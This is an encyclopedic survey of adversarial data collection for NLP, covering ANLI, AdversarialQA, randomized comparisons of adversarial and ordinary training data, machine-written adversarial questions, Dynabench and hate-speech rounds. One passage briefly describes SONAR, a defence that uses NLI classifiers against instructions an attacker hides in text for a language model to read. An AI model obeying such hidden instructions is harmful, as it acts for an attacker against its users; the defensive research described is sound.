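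The ranking of the models is less reliable than the spread of their scores. The researchers used one prompt for all the models and switched reasoning off wherever they could, and several models strongly favoured one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low ranking may reflect this setup more than its ability. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had the highest ANLI score, but it answered only the first 400 items of each task. The study doesn't include the strongest closed models of late 2026, so ANLI could already be saturated for them. Scores may not have much room to rise, because in the original collection an individual checker agreed with the writer's label only about 85% of the time.

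With the nouns removed, every model that answered directly kept at least 1.5 times as much of its performance on MNLI as on ANLI, and most kept more than twice as much. People find many sentences impossible to label without their nouns, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take high scores in this test as a sign of shortcuts in MNLI. To rule out memorisation, they had two other language models write new items, some in MNLI's style and some without its known clues, and had volunteers check them. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%).

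This is good evidence that writing style creates shortcuts, and that ANLI has fewer of the kind found in MNLI. But ANLI's passages are also longer and contain more names and dates, so removing the nouns takes away more of the information a reader needs. The results favor ANLI less clearly when the passage is removed instead and the model sees only the hypothesis. In that test, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer also kept more on ANLI, while Qwen and the OLMo models kept less. Many ANLI hypotheses are claims about real people and places on Wikipedia, and a model that knows the facts could judge some of them without the passage.

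Both studies also looked for signs that models had seen the test items in pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, and found 72% of the first round's passages but under 4% of its longer hypotheses. Madaan and colleagues found overlapping text for almost every ANLI item, but no convincing evidence that the overlap raised scores. The overlap comes largely from Wikipedia itself, so a model that has seen the passages has not necessarily seen the hypotheses.

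Researchers also still use ANLI as the difficult case in studies of other topics. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) includes it among the out-of-domain tests for models fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), replacing a text with a graph of simple statements lowered performance by 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 on ANLI.

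### ANLI as training data

Nie and colleagues imagined repeating collection and retraining indefinitely, and several of them later pursued this idea with Dynabench, a platform for tests that keep changing. In practice, ANLI has been used for longer as one of many datasets in large training mixtures.

The best-documented case is FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter Google model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 datasets as instructions and fine-tuned the model on them, a method called instruction tuning. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups by task. To test FLAN on one kind of task, they trained a version without any datasets of that kind. The versions tested on translation or factual questions therefore trained on ANLI, while the version tested on ANLI trained on no NLI data. That version still scored much higher than GPT-3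 on ANLI, even when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples.

Each dataset could contribute at most 30,000 examples to the mixture, and examples beyond the first 3,000 did not increase its weight, so ANLI's share was small. Wei and colleagues measured the effect of adding more groups of tasks but noted that their experiment could not show which group helped most. They held out NLI, among other groups, for testing, so the experiment provides no evidence on ANLI as training data.

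Google's later Flan 2022 collection has more than 1,800 tasks and includes the 2021 mixture. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) left out one source at a time and retrained a model with 3 billion parameters. Without the 2021 mixture, the model's MMLU score fell from 47.3 to 45.7, and its average on eight tasks represented in the training data fell from 64.9 to 55.3. Four of those eight are NLI tests, so some of the second drop is expected from removing training data for the same tasks. Because the experiment removed all the 2021 datasets together, ANLI's contribution to either drop is unknown.

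ANLI also helped to train public classifiers that can sort texts into categories absent from their training data. Such a classifier treats the text as the premise and a sentence such as "This text is about sport" as the hypothesis, then estimates whether the text entails it. Two widely shared versions of DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on data that included MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses NLI models of this kind in SONAR, a defence against instructions that an attacker hides in text for a language model to read. SONAR worked about equally well with either DeBERTa model and with an older classifier trained on MNLI alone. ANLI made no obvious difference there, but the comparison is rough because the three classifiers also differ in size and design.

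None of these projects trained the same model with and without ANLI while leaving everything else unchanged. The closest experiment is still the one in the original paper, which used models from 2019.

The human writers may be the easiest part of the method to replace. In *VAULT* (2025), a language model writes hypotheses meant to fool a small RoBERTa classifier, and an example counts as valid only if three other language models all agree on its label. Training on these examples raised the classifier's accuracy on SNLI from 88.5% to as much as 92.1%, while a comparison model trained with other additional data reached 89.4%. The models that wrote and checked the examples are over a hundred times the size of the classifier, so the gain may come as much from what they had already learned about the task as from training the classifier on its own mistakes.

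## Controlled experiments on adversarial training data

The matched-size comparison for Adversarial NLI changed both the source of the text and the way people wrote the examples, so it could not isolate the effect of the adversary model. In 2020 and 2021, researchers came closer to isolating it by using the same passages and equal numbers of examples. Most of these experiments used extractive question answering, the task in SQuAD. Their results conflict, partly because some researchers trained on every example people wrote against a model, while others trained only on the examples that fooled it.

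### Three adversaries on the same passages

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected questions about SQuAD passages against three adversary models. From weakest to strongest, these were BiDAF (a network that predates BERT), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. A worker wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then gave its own answer. The researchers compared the two answers with an F1 score based on shared words, which is 100% when the answers match and 0% when they have no word in common. If the score was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again. The threshold is lenient so that "New York City" still counts as correct when the worker highlighted "New York".

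Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions that beat it, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for development and testing. The three sets together are called AdversarialQA. As a control, the researchers took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages.

The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa after fine-tuning on each set, averaged over ten runs. DROP's questions often require counting or comparing, and Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google.

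| Training questions | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on any of the adversarial sets made RoBERTa better at adversarial questions and worse at ordinary SQuAD questions. The weakest adversary, BiDAF, produced the best training data overall. Training on questions that BiDAF had answered incorrectly lowered RoBERTa's SQuAD score by only 2.8 points and raised its Natural Questions score by 4.1. On the questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly, this training gave it a score of 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on more questions of that kind. BERT showed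 much the same pattern. BiDAF, however, learned very little from any of the adversarial sets, and its SQuAD score fell from 54 to about 20.

The gains on DROP are less general than they look, because DROP's creators had also used BiDAF as an adversary. In samples of 100 questions, Bartolo and colleagues found that 60% of DROP's questions required a comparison. The share was 11% in the set of questions that BiDAF had failed to answer correctly, but only 1% in the equivalent set for BERT and 3% in the one for RoBERTa. Training on the BiDAF set probably helped most on DROP because both include comparison questions, which BiDAF was bad at.

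Questions written against stronger models differed more from ordinary ones. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the sampled SQuAD questions but for only 8% of those that beat BiDAF, and the stronger the model, the more often questions required combining several facts. Question quality may also have fallen as the models got stronger. When three other people tried to answer each development and test question, at least one matched the writer's answer for 88% of the questions that beat BiDAF, 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. The researchers removed the unmatched questions from those sets but didn't check every training question this way, so the set written against RoBERTa probably contains the most faulty training examples.

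Some questions also fooled the original model because of chance variation in its training run. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with new random seeds, it gave exactly the right answer to 19% of the test questions that the original model had missed.

The drop in SQuAD scores disappeared when the training data also included ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 86.3 after training on all of SQuAD and between 86.5 and 86.7 after training on SQuAD plus any one adversarial set.

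Different people wrote the SQuAD control questions years earlier, so some of the differences could come from the writers instead of the adversary.

### Assigning writers at random

Kaushik and colleagues dealt with that problem by assigning 741 question writers at random to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT-Large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-Large, a pretrained model of about the same size, and the third wrote without a model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

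The comparison used only a fraction of these questions. For each passage, the first training set received whichever of the five questions had fooled BERT. The second received the same number chosen at random from the same five, and the third received the same number chosen at random from the ordinary questions about that passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The researchers built three more sets for ELECTRA in the same way, with about 14,600 questions each.

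They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every training set. They tested the models out of domain on AdversarialQA and the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 question-answering competition. For the training sets built around BERT's mistakes, the table shows the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer. Each figure is an unweighted average of the published scores for AdversarialQA's three parts or MRQA's twelve datasets.

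| Model and test | Ordinary questions | Adversarial, chosen at random | Adversarial, fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AdversarialQA | 17.7% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
| RoBERTa, AdversarialQA | 24.3% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| ELECTRA, AdversarialQA | 20.6% | 24.0% | 20.6% |
| BERT, MRQA | 33.2% | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| RoBERTa, MRQA | 43.9% | 42.6% | 38.0% |
| ELECTRA, MRQA | 35.9% | 34.5% | 29.5% |

Training on adversarial questions clearly helped RoBERTa on AdversarialQA, but gave the other two models little or no advantage. On the MRQA datasets, all three models did better on average after training on ordinary questions. BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions that had fooled it, and on six of those nine the difference was more than 10 points.

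DROP was the main exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4% on it after training on ordinary questions and 38.1% after training on randomly chosen adversarial ones. ELECTRA also improved, from 17.5% to 21.1%, but BERT did not. Without DROP, RoBERTa's average score would be 2.6 points lower with the random adversarial set than with ordinary questions, instead of 1.3 points lower.

Adding questions to existing data gave similar results. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on MRQA after training on the 23,100 existing questions that the researchers had used to prepare the adversary models. Adding the ordinary questions raised this average to 47.7%, and adding the random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0%. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2%, even though they increased the training data by almost 50%.

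### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The same writers produced the randomly chosen questions and the questions that fooled BERT, under the same instructions and incentives. Replacing the questions that fooled BERT with random ones removed roughly 70% to 80% of the average MRQA deficit, depending on the model. Most of the deficit therefore came from selecting questions that fooled BERT rather than from asking writers to try to fool it. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that the process of adversarial collection may matter more than whether a question fools the model.

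The mix of questions offers a partial explanation. These are counts of opening words in the three development sets built around BERT's mistakes, which have 1,130 questions each:

| First word | Ordinary | Adversarial, chosen at random | Adversarial, fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

A writer could double the base pay by fooling the model with all five questions, so writers had a reason to stop asking about things the model usually got right. BERT seems to have been good at dates and names. The writers asked fewer "when" questions, and keeping only the questions that fooled the model then removed about half of the remaining "when" questions. The resulting training data contains few examples of a very common kind of question. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that filtering can have the same effect.

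The effect was similar for people writing questions against ELECTRA. The corresponding development sets had 223 questions about dates in the ordinary version, 157 in the random adversarial version and 86 in the version made up of questions ELECTRA had answered incorrectly.

The incentive may also have led writers to ask more numerical questions. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 7 of the ordinary questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the random adversarial questions and 11 of those that fooled BERT. This is consistent with the gains on DROP but can't fully explain them. The samples from the ELECTRA experiment had almost equal numbers of such questions, yet RoBERTa still scored nearly 7 points higher on DROP after training on random adversarial questions from that experiment.

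Faulty questions are another likely cause. A model can appear to be wrong because the writer highlighted the wrong words or asked something unclear. One question that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which needs two answers when the format allows one. One writer asked for the number that is one digit less than the largest number in the passage, despite instructions not to ask about the passage's structure. Checkers saw only about 20% of the questions. Selecting the questions a model appears to get wrong then increases the share with uncaught mistakes, though the study did not measure by how much.

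In the earlier ANLI results, by contrast, confirmed errors made better training data than unverified attempts. But ANLI's test sets also consist entirely of confirmed errors, which favors training data of that kind.

### A second randomized comparison

A later study, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), also assigned workers at random but got a different result. It mainly tested software that helps people write questions, but it also compared ordinary and adversarial collection without such help. Both methods used passages from the same pool of Wikipedia text, and each produced 2,000 valid questions. Workers in the adversarial group earned a bonus for fooling the model but could also submit questions that hadn't fooled it. Three other people checked each question.

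The researchers fine-tuned ELECTRA-Large on each set and measured F1:

| Test | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| AdversarialQA, beat BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| AdversarialQA, beat BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| AdversarialQA, beat RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| MRQA average | 52.0 | 58.8 |

This time, training on the adversarial questions also gave better results on MRQA, by almost 7 points. The adversary was an ELECTRA model that had already trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-written questions. Only 1.86% of the adversarial group's questions fooled it, or about 37 in 2,000, so the gain must have come almost entirely from questions that it answered correctly. This strongly supports Kaushik and colleagues' point that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding, although the two studies had different results on whether trying helps on tests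 from other sources.

Bartolo and colleagues point out that 2,000 questions is a small training set and that the benefits of adversarial collection tend to be larger when data are scarce. Their result doesn't show that the advantage would remain with the 11,300 questions Kaushik and colleagues used.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Both randomized comparisons used a single round of collection. Supporters of adversarial collection hope that many rounds, with a better model each time, will eventually cover most of what a task requires. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a scale small enough to allow twenty rounds. It used only two NLI labels, entailed and not entailed, and only ten passages, all from old books. Their subjects include how a telephone carries sound, the childhood of the scientist Michael Faraday,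 and a badly built squirrel cage.

They collected hypotheses in three ways at the same time, with different workers for each:

- One group wrote without a model.
- Another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- The third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the group's hypotheses so far.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. The researchers kept an example if the first three checkers agreed on its label or, when those three were split, if four out of five agreed. The example did not need to have fooled a model. This left 7,684 ordinary examples, 7,102 from the fixed adversary and 6,911 from the updated one.

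The hypotheses from the last round illustrate the difference. One person writing without a model stated that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage about him makes fairly plain. Another, writing against the updated model, wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts," which the model got wrong. To see that this follows from the passage, a reader has to notice that Faraday's father was one of ten children.

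For the main test, eight NLI researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten passages without using a model. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 because too few workers agreed with the intended label. Individual workers were right 93.2% of the time on the rest.

After four rounds, the RoBERTa model trained on ordinary examples was still ahead of those trained on adversarial examples, but it improved little after that, while they kept getting better. After twenty rounds, the model trained against the updated adversary reached 84.4% accuracy. Wallace and colleagues report that it made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained against the fixed adversary scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant. The most accurate model also had the fewest training examples,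 so the amount of data can't explain its lead.

The advantage was smaller for a model that had not been the adversary. The researchers trained ALBERT, another relative of BERT, on the complete collections:

| Training data | ALBERT's accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No examples about these passages | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Ordinary | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| Fixed adversary | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Updated adversary | 85.8% | 14.2% |

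ALBERT made 16% fewer errors when trained on data collected with an updated adversary than when trained on ordinary data. About half of this 2.7-point gain came from having any adversary and the rest from updating it. RoBERTa may have benefited more partly because writers found that particular model's weaknesses, which its training data then addressed.

Adversarial examples took longer to write and check, and each cost about twice as much as an ordinary example. Wallace and colleagues still considered them the better value for a long project, because the ordinary data had largely stopped helping. Ordinary data are the better value for a short project, since they were cheaper and more effective in the early rounds.

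The researchers also found fewer signs of known shortcuts in the adversarial data:

| | Ordinary | Fixed adversary | Updated adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share labelled with the commoner label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| High-overlap hypotheses that are entailed | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Average words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
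| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |

The first row overstates the improvement, because the labels in the ordinary data were also less balanced. The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the more common label by about 17 points on ordinary data, 13 with the fixed adversary and 15 with the updated one. Hypothesis-only accuracy is also hard to interpret because there were only ten passages. A model trained on hundreds of labelled hypotheses about Faraday can learn facts about him and use those facts, rather than annotation artifacts, to judge new hypotheses without seeing the passage.

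Two tests on other material are more informative about shortcuts and general ability. HANS checks whether models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment, and one of MNLI's test sets covers genres not seen in training. All three models performed about equally well on both, and about as well as the RoBERTa model they had started from. Training on the adversarial examples made RoBERTa better at judging statements about ten passages, but not measurably better at inference elsewhere or less reliant on word overlap.

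### Why the studies disagree

The Kaushik and Wallace papers report fairly similar results on material from other sources, although their abstracts seem to contradict each other. On that material, Kaushik and colleagues found a disadvantage for adversarial data, and Wallace and colleagues found no difference. The clear advantage for adversarial data in Wallace and colleagues' twenty-round study was on new hypotheses about passages the model had trained on. The smaller randomized comparison used a different design from both.

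| | Kaushik and colleagues | Bartolo and colleagues, *Models in the Loop* | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Question answering | Question answering | NLI, two labels |
| Passages | About 3,400 for the BERT sets | Drawn from a pool of 10,109 | 10 |
| Training examples per method | About 11,300 for the BERT sets | 2,000 | About 7,000 |
| Rounds | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Adversary | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed or updated |
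| Adversarial examples kept | Successes, or a random selection | All valid ones | All valid ones |
| Checking | About 20% of questions | Every question | Every hypothesis |
| Result on other sources | Ordinary data ahead | Adversarial data ahead | No clear difference |

Updating the adversary is the most obvious difference between the Kaushik and Wallace studies, but it can't fully explain their different results, because even the fixed adversary in the twenty-round study eventually produced better data than no adversary. The number of examples per passage is a more promising explanation. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 per passage, while the training sets built around BERT's mistakes had about three. Writers can easily find three obvious and useful questions about a passage without an adversary. After several hundred, they mostly repeat one another, and a reward for fooling a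 model gives them a reason to look for something new. The early lead and later plateau of the data collected without an adversary fit this explanation.

The choice of test pushed the results in the same direction. The experts deliberately covered many kinds of reasoning, including difficult ones, so their test suits a training set with varied and complicated hypotheses. Kaushik and colleagues had no comparable test, but they tested on ordinary questions about their own passages. RoBERTa scored 74.4% on these after training on ordinary questions, 72.5% after training on the random adversarial set and 67.9% after training on the questions that fooled BERT. A test tends to favor a training set it resembles, and neither the experts' hypotheses nor the ordinary questions are a neutral sample of what people might ask.

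How examples are selected and checked probably matters as well. Kaushik and colleagues got their worst results when they trained only on examples that fooled the model, which the other two studies did not do. Those studies also checked every example, so a wrong label was less likely to stay in the data just because it made the model look wrong.

These explanations don't account for all the results. *Models in the Loop* found a large benefit on data from other sources with one round, a fixed adversary and only 2,000 questions, although Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary data worked better when the dataset was small. The experiments also differ in their tasks and adversaries. None of them varied the number of rounds, the coverage of the passages and the amount of checking one at a time, so the relative importance of these factors can only be inferred.

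These experiments also fine-tuned models released between 2018 and 2020, with well under a billion parameters. Models from 2025 and 2026 are much larger and are pretrained on far more varied text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand adversarial questions might therefore improve them less, and a skewed mix of questions might harm their performance less.

### Machine-written adversarial questions

Cost is a persistent objection to adversarial collection, and a program that imitates adversarial writers could produce far more questions than people can. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, tried this with BART, a model that generates text. Their method has four steps:

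1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Use a trained model to pick out stretches of text that could serve as answers.
3. Have BART write a question for each answer. It learned to do this from 10,000 SQuAD questions and the AdversarialQA training set.
4. Ask six question-answering models to answer the question. If at least five agree with the intended answer, keep it. Otherwise, if at least two of the models agree with each other, use their answer as the new label. Discard the question if no two agree.

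These questions are adversarial only because BART learned from questions that people wrote while trying to beat a model. The filter keeps a question only if models agree on its answer, which is nearly the opposite of selecting questions that fool a model.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa first on 314,811 such questions about SQuAD passages, then on the human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Next, they ran a randomized trial in which workers tried to fool one of four models without knowing which. Workers earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents for each confirmed error. The middle columns of the table give F1 on the three parts of AdversarialQA.

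| RoBERTa's training data | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | How often people fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same and 314,811 machine-written questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same and 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The live trial is the strongest evidence here because people could adapt to each model, and adding machine-written questions to the training data still halved the rate at which they fooled it. Adding AdversarialQA alone had lowered that rate by only about 3 points, although it raised the model's score by almost 27 points on questions that had fooled RoBERTa. A large gain on a fixed adversarial test may therefore mean only a modest gain against people who can change their approach. The machine-written questions also improved RoBERTa's scores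 on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. Adding 1.5 million more, about other Wikipedia passages, raised some of those scores further but made the model easier to fool.

These figures don't establish that the adversarial style was responsible, because the comparison model had hundreds of thousands fewer training examples. An earlier step of the project does include a matched-size comparison. The researchers trained BART on different sources, had each version write about 87,600 questions, and trained RoBERTa on those questions alone:

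| What BART learned from | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 80.1 | 53.0 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| Both | 84.7 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |

Much as with human-written questions, machine-written questions in an adversarial style improved results on hard tests but slightly worsened them on SQuAD, and a mixture avoided the loss. The mixture's advantage may come partly from better questions. In samples of 30, 93% of its questions were valid, compared with 90% from the generator trained on SQuAD and 77% from the one trained on AdversarialQA. The researchers did not repeat the live trial or the MRQA tests with equally many ordinary machine-written questions, so it is unknown how much of those gains came from the adversarial style.

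### Assistants for human writers

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues gave crowdworkers a question generator as an assistant. A worker highlighted an answer, and the assistant suggested a question that the worker could accept, edit or ignore. In some versions, it also suggested the answer. The researchers varied the assistant's training data and how it chose suggestions. It could offer the questions to which it assigned the highest probability, those the adversary answered worst, or those on which the adversary was least confident. Including the two unassisted groups, there were twenty settings with 2,000 questions each.

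The table shows selected results. "Time per success" is the median working time per valid question that fooled the adversary. The last two columns are F1 scores for ELECTRA after training on the questions.

| Setting | Seconds per question | Fooled the adversary | Time per success | Beat RoBERTa | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 minutes | 21.1 | 52.0 |
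| Ordinary, probable questions | 37.5 | 0.62% | 145 minutes | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 minutes | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, SQuAD-trained assistant, uncertain questions | 62.1 | 2.41% | 55 minutes | 24.4 | 58.4 |
| Adversarial, suggested answers and probable questions | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 minutes | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, suggested answers and hard questions | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 minutes | 30.3 | 55.2 |

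The assistants in the last two rows were trained on AdversarialQA. Writers who used them worked faster than people who wrote ordinary questions unaided, and the assistants raised the rate of fooling the adversary up to fivefold. This greatly reduces the work of building a hard test. Training on the resulting questions also improved ELECTRA on the hardest parts of AdversarialQA, but this may be only because the questions imitate that dataset's style.

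ELECTRA scored 58.8 on MRQA when trained on questions that people wrote without an assistant. None of the fifteen assisted adversarial settings matched this. Their scores ranged from 54.5 to 58.4, and the settings that fooled the adversary most often were among the worst, at around 55. Time per success is therefore a misleading measure of value for training data. One assistant cut the time per success by a factor of seven, but ELECTRA scored lower on other datasets when trained on the resulting questions than when trained on those people wrote themselves, most of which had not fooled any model.

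## Dynabench: a platform for tests that keep changing

Kaushik et al. and Wallace et al. ran their experiments on Dynabench, a website that Facebook AI (now Meta AI) launched in September 2020. ANLI and AdversarialQA were finished datasets, which a strong enough model could eventually solve. Dynabench's founders wanted to keep collecting data for as long as models improved, using each generation of models as the adversary for the next round.

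### The case for a live test

Meta AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), gives benchmark saturation as a main reason for building the platform. Researchers took about 18 years to build models that matched people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years to surpass people on ImageNet, and about a year to do so on GLUE, a collection of language tests. Yet the announcement describes models as still far from understanding language the way people do.

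Facebook's researchers proposed measuring how often a model makes mistakes when people try to fool it. They compared this to an oral exam, where a student who has memorized facts can't prepare for every follow-up question. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used the same confirmed error rate that Nie and colleagues had reported for ANLI.

Meta AI also claimed that the process "cannot saturate." People can always start another round, so the supply of test examples never runs out. But the error rate can still fall close to zero. In *Models in the Loop*, only 1.86% of the questions that people wrote without an assistant fooled the adversary. If people fool all the leading models that rarely, it takes many attempts to tell the models apart.

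### How a round runs

A task owner, usually a research group, chooses one or more current models as adversaries and supplies any background texts. Collection then works much as it did for ANLI: the model answers live, and other people check the labels. In sentiment analysis, a writer might try to fool the model with a positive restaurant review that praises the tacos and says it "stinks" that the reviewer can't return soon. The writer can also see which words most influenced the model's answer and, after an error, suggest what may have caused it.

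The owner periodically releases the collected examples. When newer models get most of them right, those models become the adversaries for another round.

| First tasks | Rounds by April 2021 | Examples | Confirmed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate-speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

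The NLI task continued ANLI with a fourth round, in which writers tried to fool two models with different architectures so that the examples would depend less on the peculiarities of one model. The question answering task continued AdversarialQA. In sentiment analysis, the researchers found that workers produced more varied language when they edited a sentence from a real review than when they wrote one from scratch.

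Kiela and colleagues took the error rates as a sign that language processing was far from solved. However, the 33.2% figure for NLI can't be the rate for the whole collection, because ANLI's three rounds supplied all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 examples, and Nie and colleagues reported 9.5% for those rounds. It may describe the new round alone. The rate also depends on who writes the examples. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers did, so a change of writers could be mistaken for a change in the model.

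### Dynaboard and Dynatask

When a test changes, older models have no scores on the new examples, which makes them hard to compare with newer ones. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers upload their models instead of the models' answers. The platform could then run any uploaded model on a new dataset under the same conditions as the others.

Dynaboard measured five things: task performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. For fairness, it changed the gender of words or replaced names with ones typical of another ethnic group, then checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. Robustness was a similar check with typing errors and paraphrases. The leaderboard combined all five in a Dynascore:

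Dynascore = sum over the five measures of (weight × value ÷ exchange rate)

The exchange rate is the average amount by which another measure worsens for each additional point of performance, across the models on the leaderboard. If memory use rises by half a gigabyte per point, each gigabyte a model saves counts as two points. By default, performance has a weight of one half and the other four measures have one eighth each, but users could change the weights.

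DeBERTa led all four of the first leaderboards, but the combined score produced some odd results. On sentiment analysis, a program that always gave the same label got a Dynascore of 57.9, slightly more than the 57.4 of FastText, an older classifier. FastText was much better at the task (53.3 against 35.9), but the program scored 100% on fairness and robustness because its answers never changed. The exchange rates also shift when new models are added. DeBERTa's Dynascore for question answering rose from 45.9 in 2021 to 46.5 in 2022, although its performance, memory use, fairness and robustness were the same and it ran slightly slower.

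The leaderboards ranked models on fixed datasets, both adversarial and ordinary. For NLI, these were SNLI, MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI. The Dynascore did not include a model's error rate against people, which Ma and colleagues hoped to add later.

Adding a task to Dynabench originally took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that let a task owner do it in minutes by writing a short configuration file. By then the platform had 24 tasks, 589 uploaded models and 559,229 examples from 38 rounds of collection. Owners had to find and pay their own crowdworkers.

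Some of the newer projects kept the original method. In visual question answering, for example, people wrote questions about images to fool a model. Other projects used only the platform's evaluation tools. The organizers of a translation competition with more than 10,000 language pairs ran their leaderboard on Dynabench but collected no data there.

### Four rounds of hate speech

The hate-speech project, described in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), collected data over several rounds. The researchers first trained RoBERTa on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries. They then hired 20 people, trained them to recognize hate speech, and had them try to fool the model with hateful text it would miss or harmless text it would flag. After each of the first three rounds, the researchers trained a new RoBERTa model on the old and new data. They repeated some of the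 new entries up to 100 times so that the much larger public datasets would not outweigh them.

In the first round, the writers relied on their own ideas. For the second, the researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses in hate-speech models. From then on, writers created half of the entries by slightly changing other entries so that the correct label reversed, for example by switching the target of an insult from black people to the local council. They made these changes without seeing the model's answers. In the last two rounds, they also looked at real hateful posts for inspiration.

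| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Entries the model got wrong | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

The large drop after the first round may be partly due to the altered entries, since nobody had adjusted them to fool the live model. On the other hand, the writers became more skilled, so Vidgen and colleagues think that the figures may understate how much the models improved. Most of the gain was in false alarms. The share of harmless entries that the model called hateful fell from 64.6% to 23.7%, while the share of hateful entries it missed fell from 49.2% to 31.7%. (The paper's text swaps the two kinds of entry, but its totals fit only this reading.)

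The next table shows the models' macro-F1 scores on test sets from each round. About half of the test entries came from writers whose work was not in the training data. The last row shows an extra model trained only on the second round's entries.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary in round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Adversary in round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
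| Adversary in round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Adversary in round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
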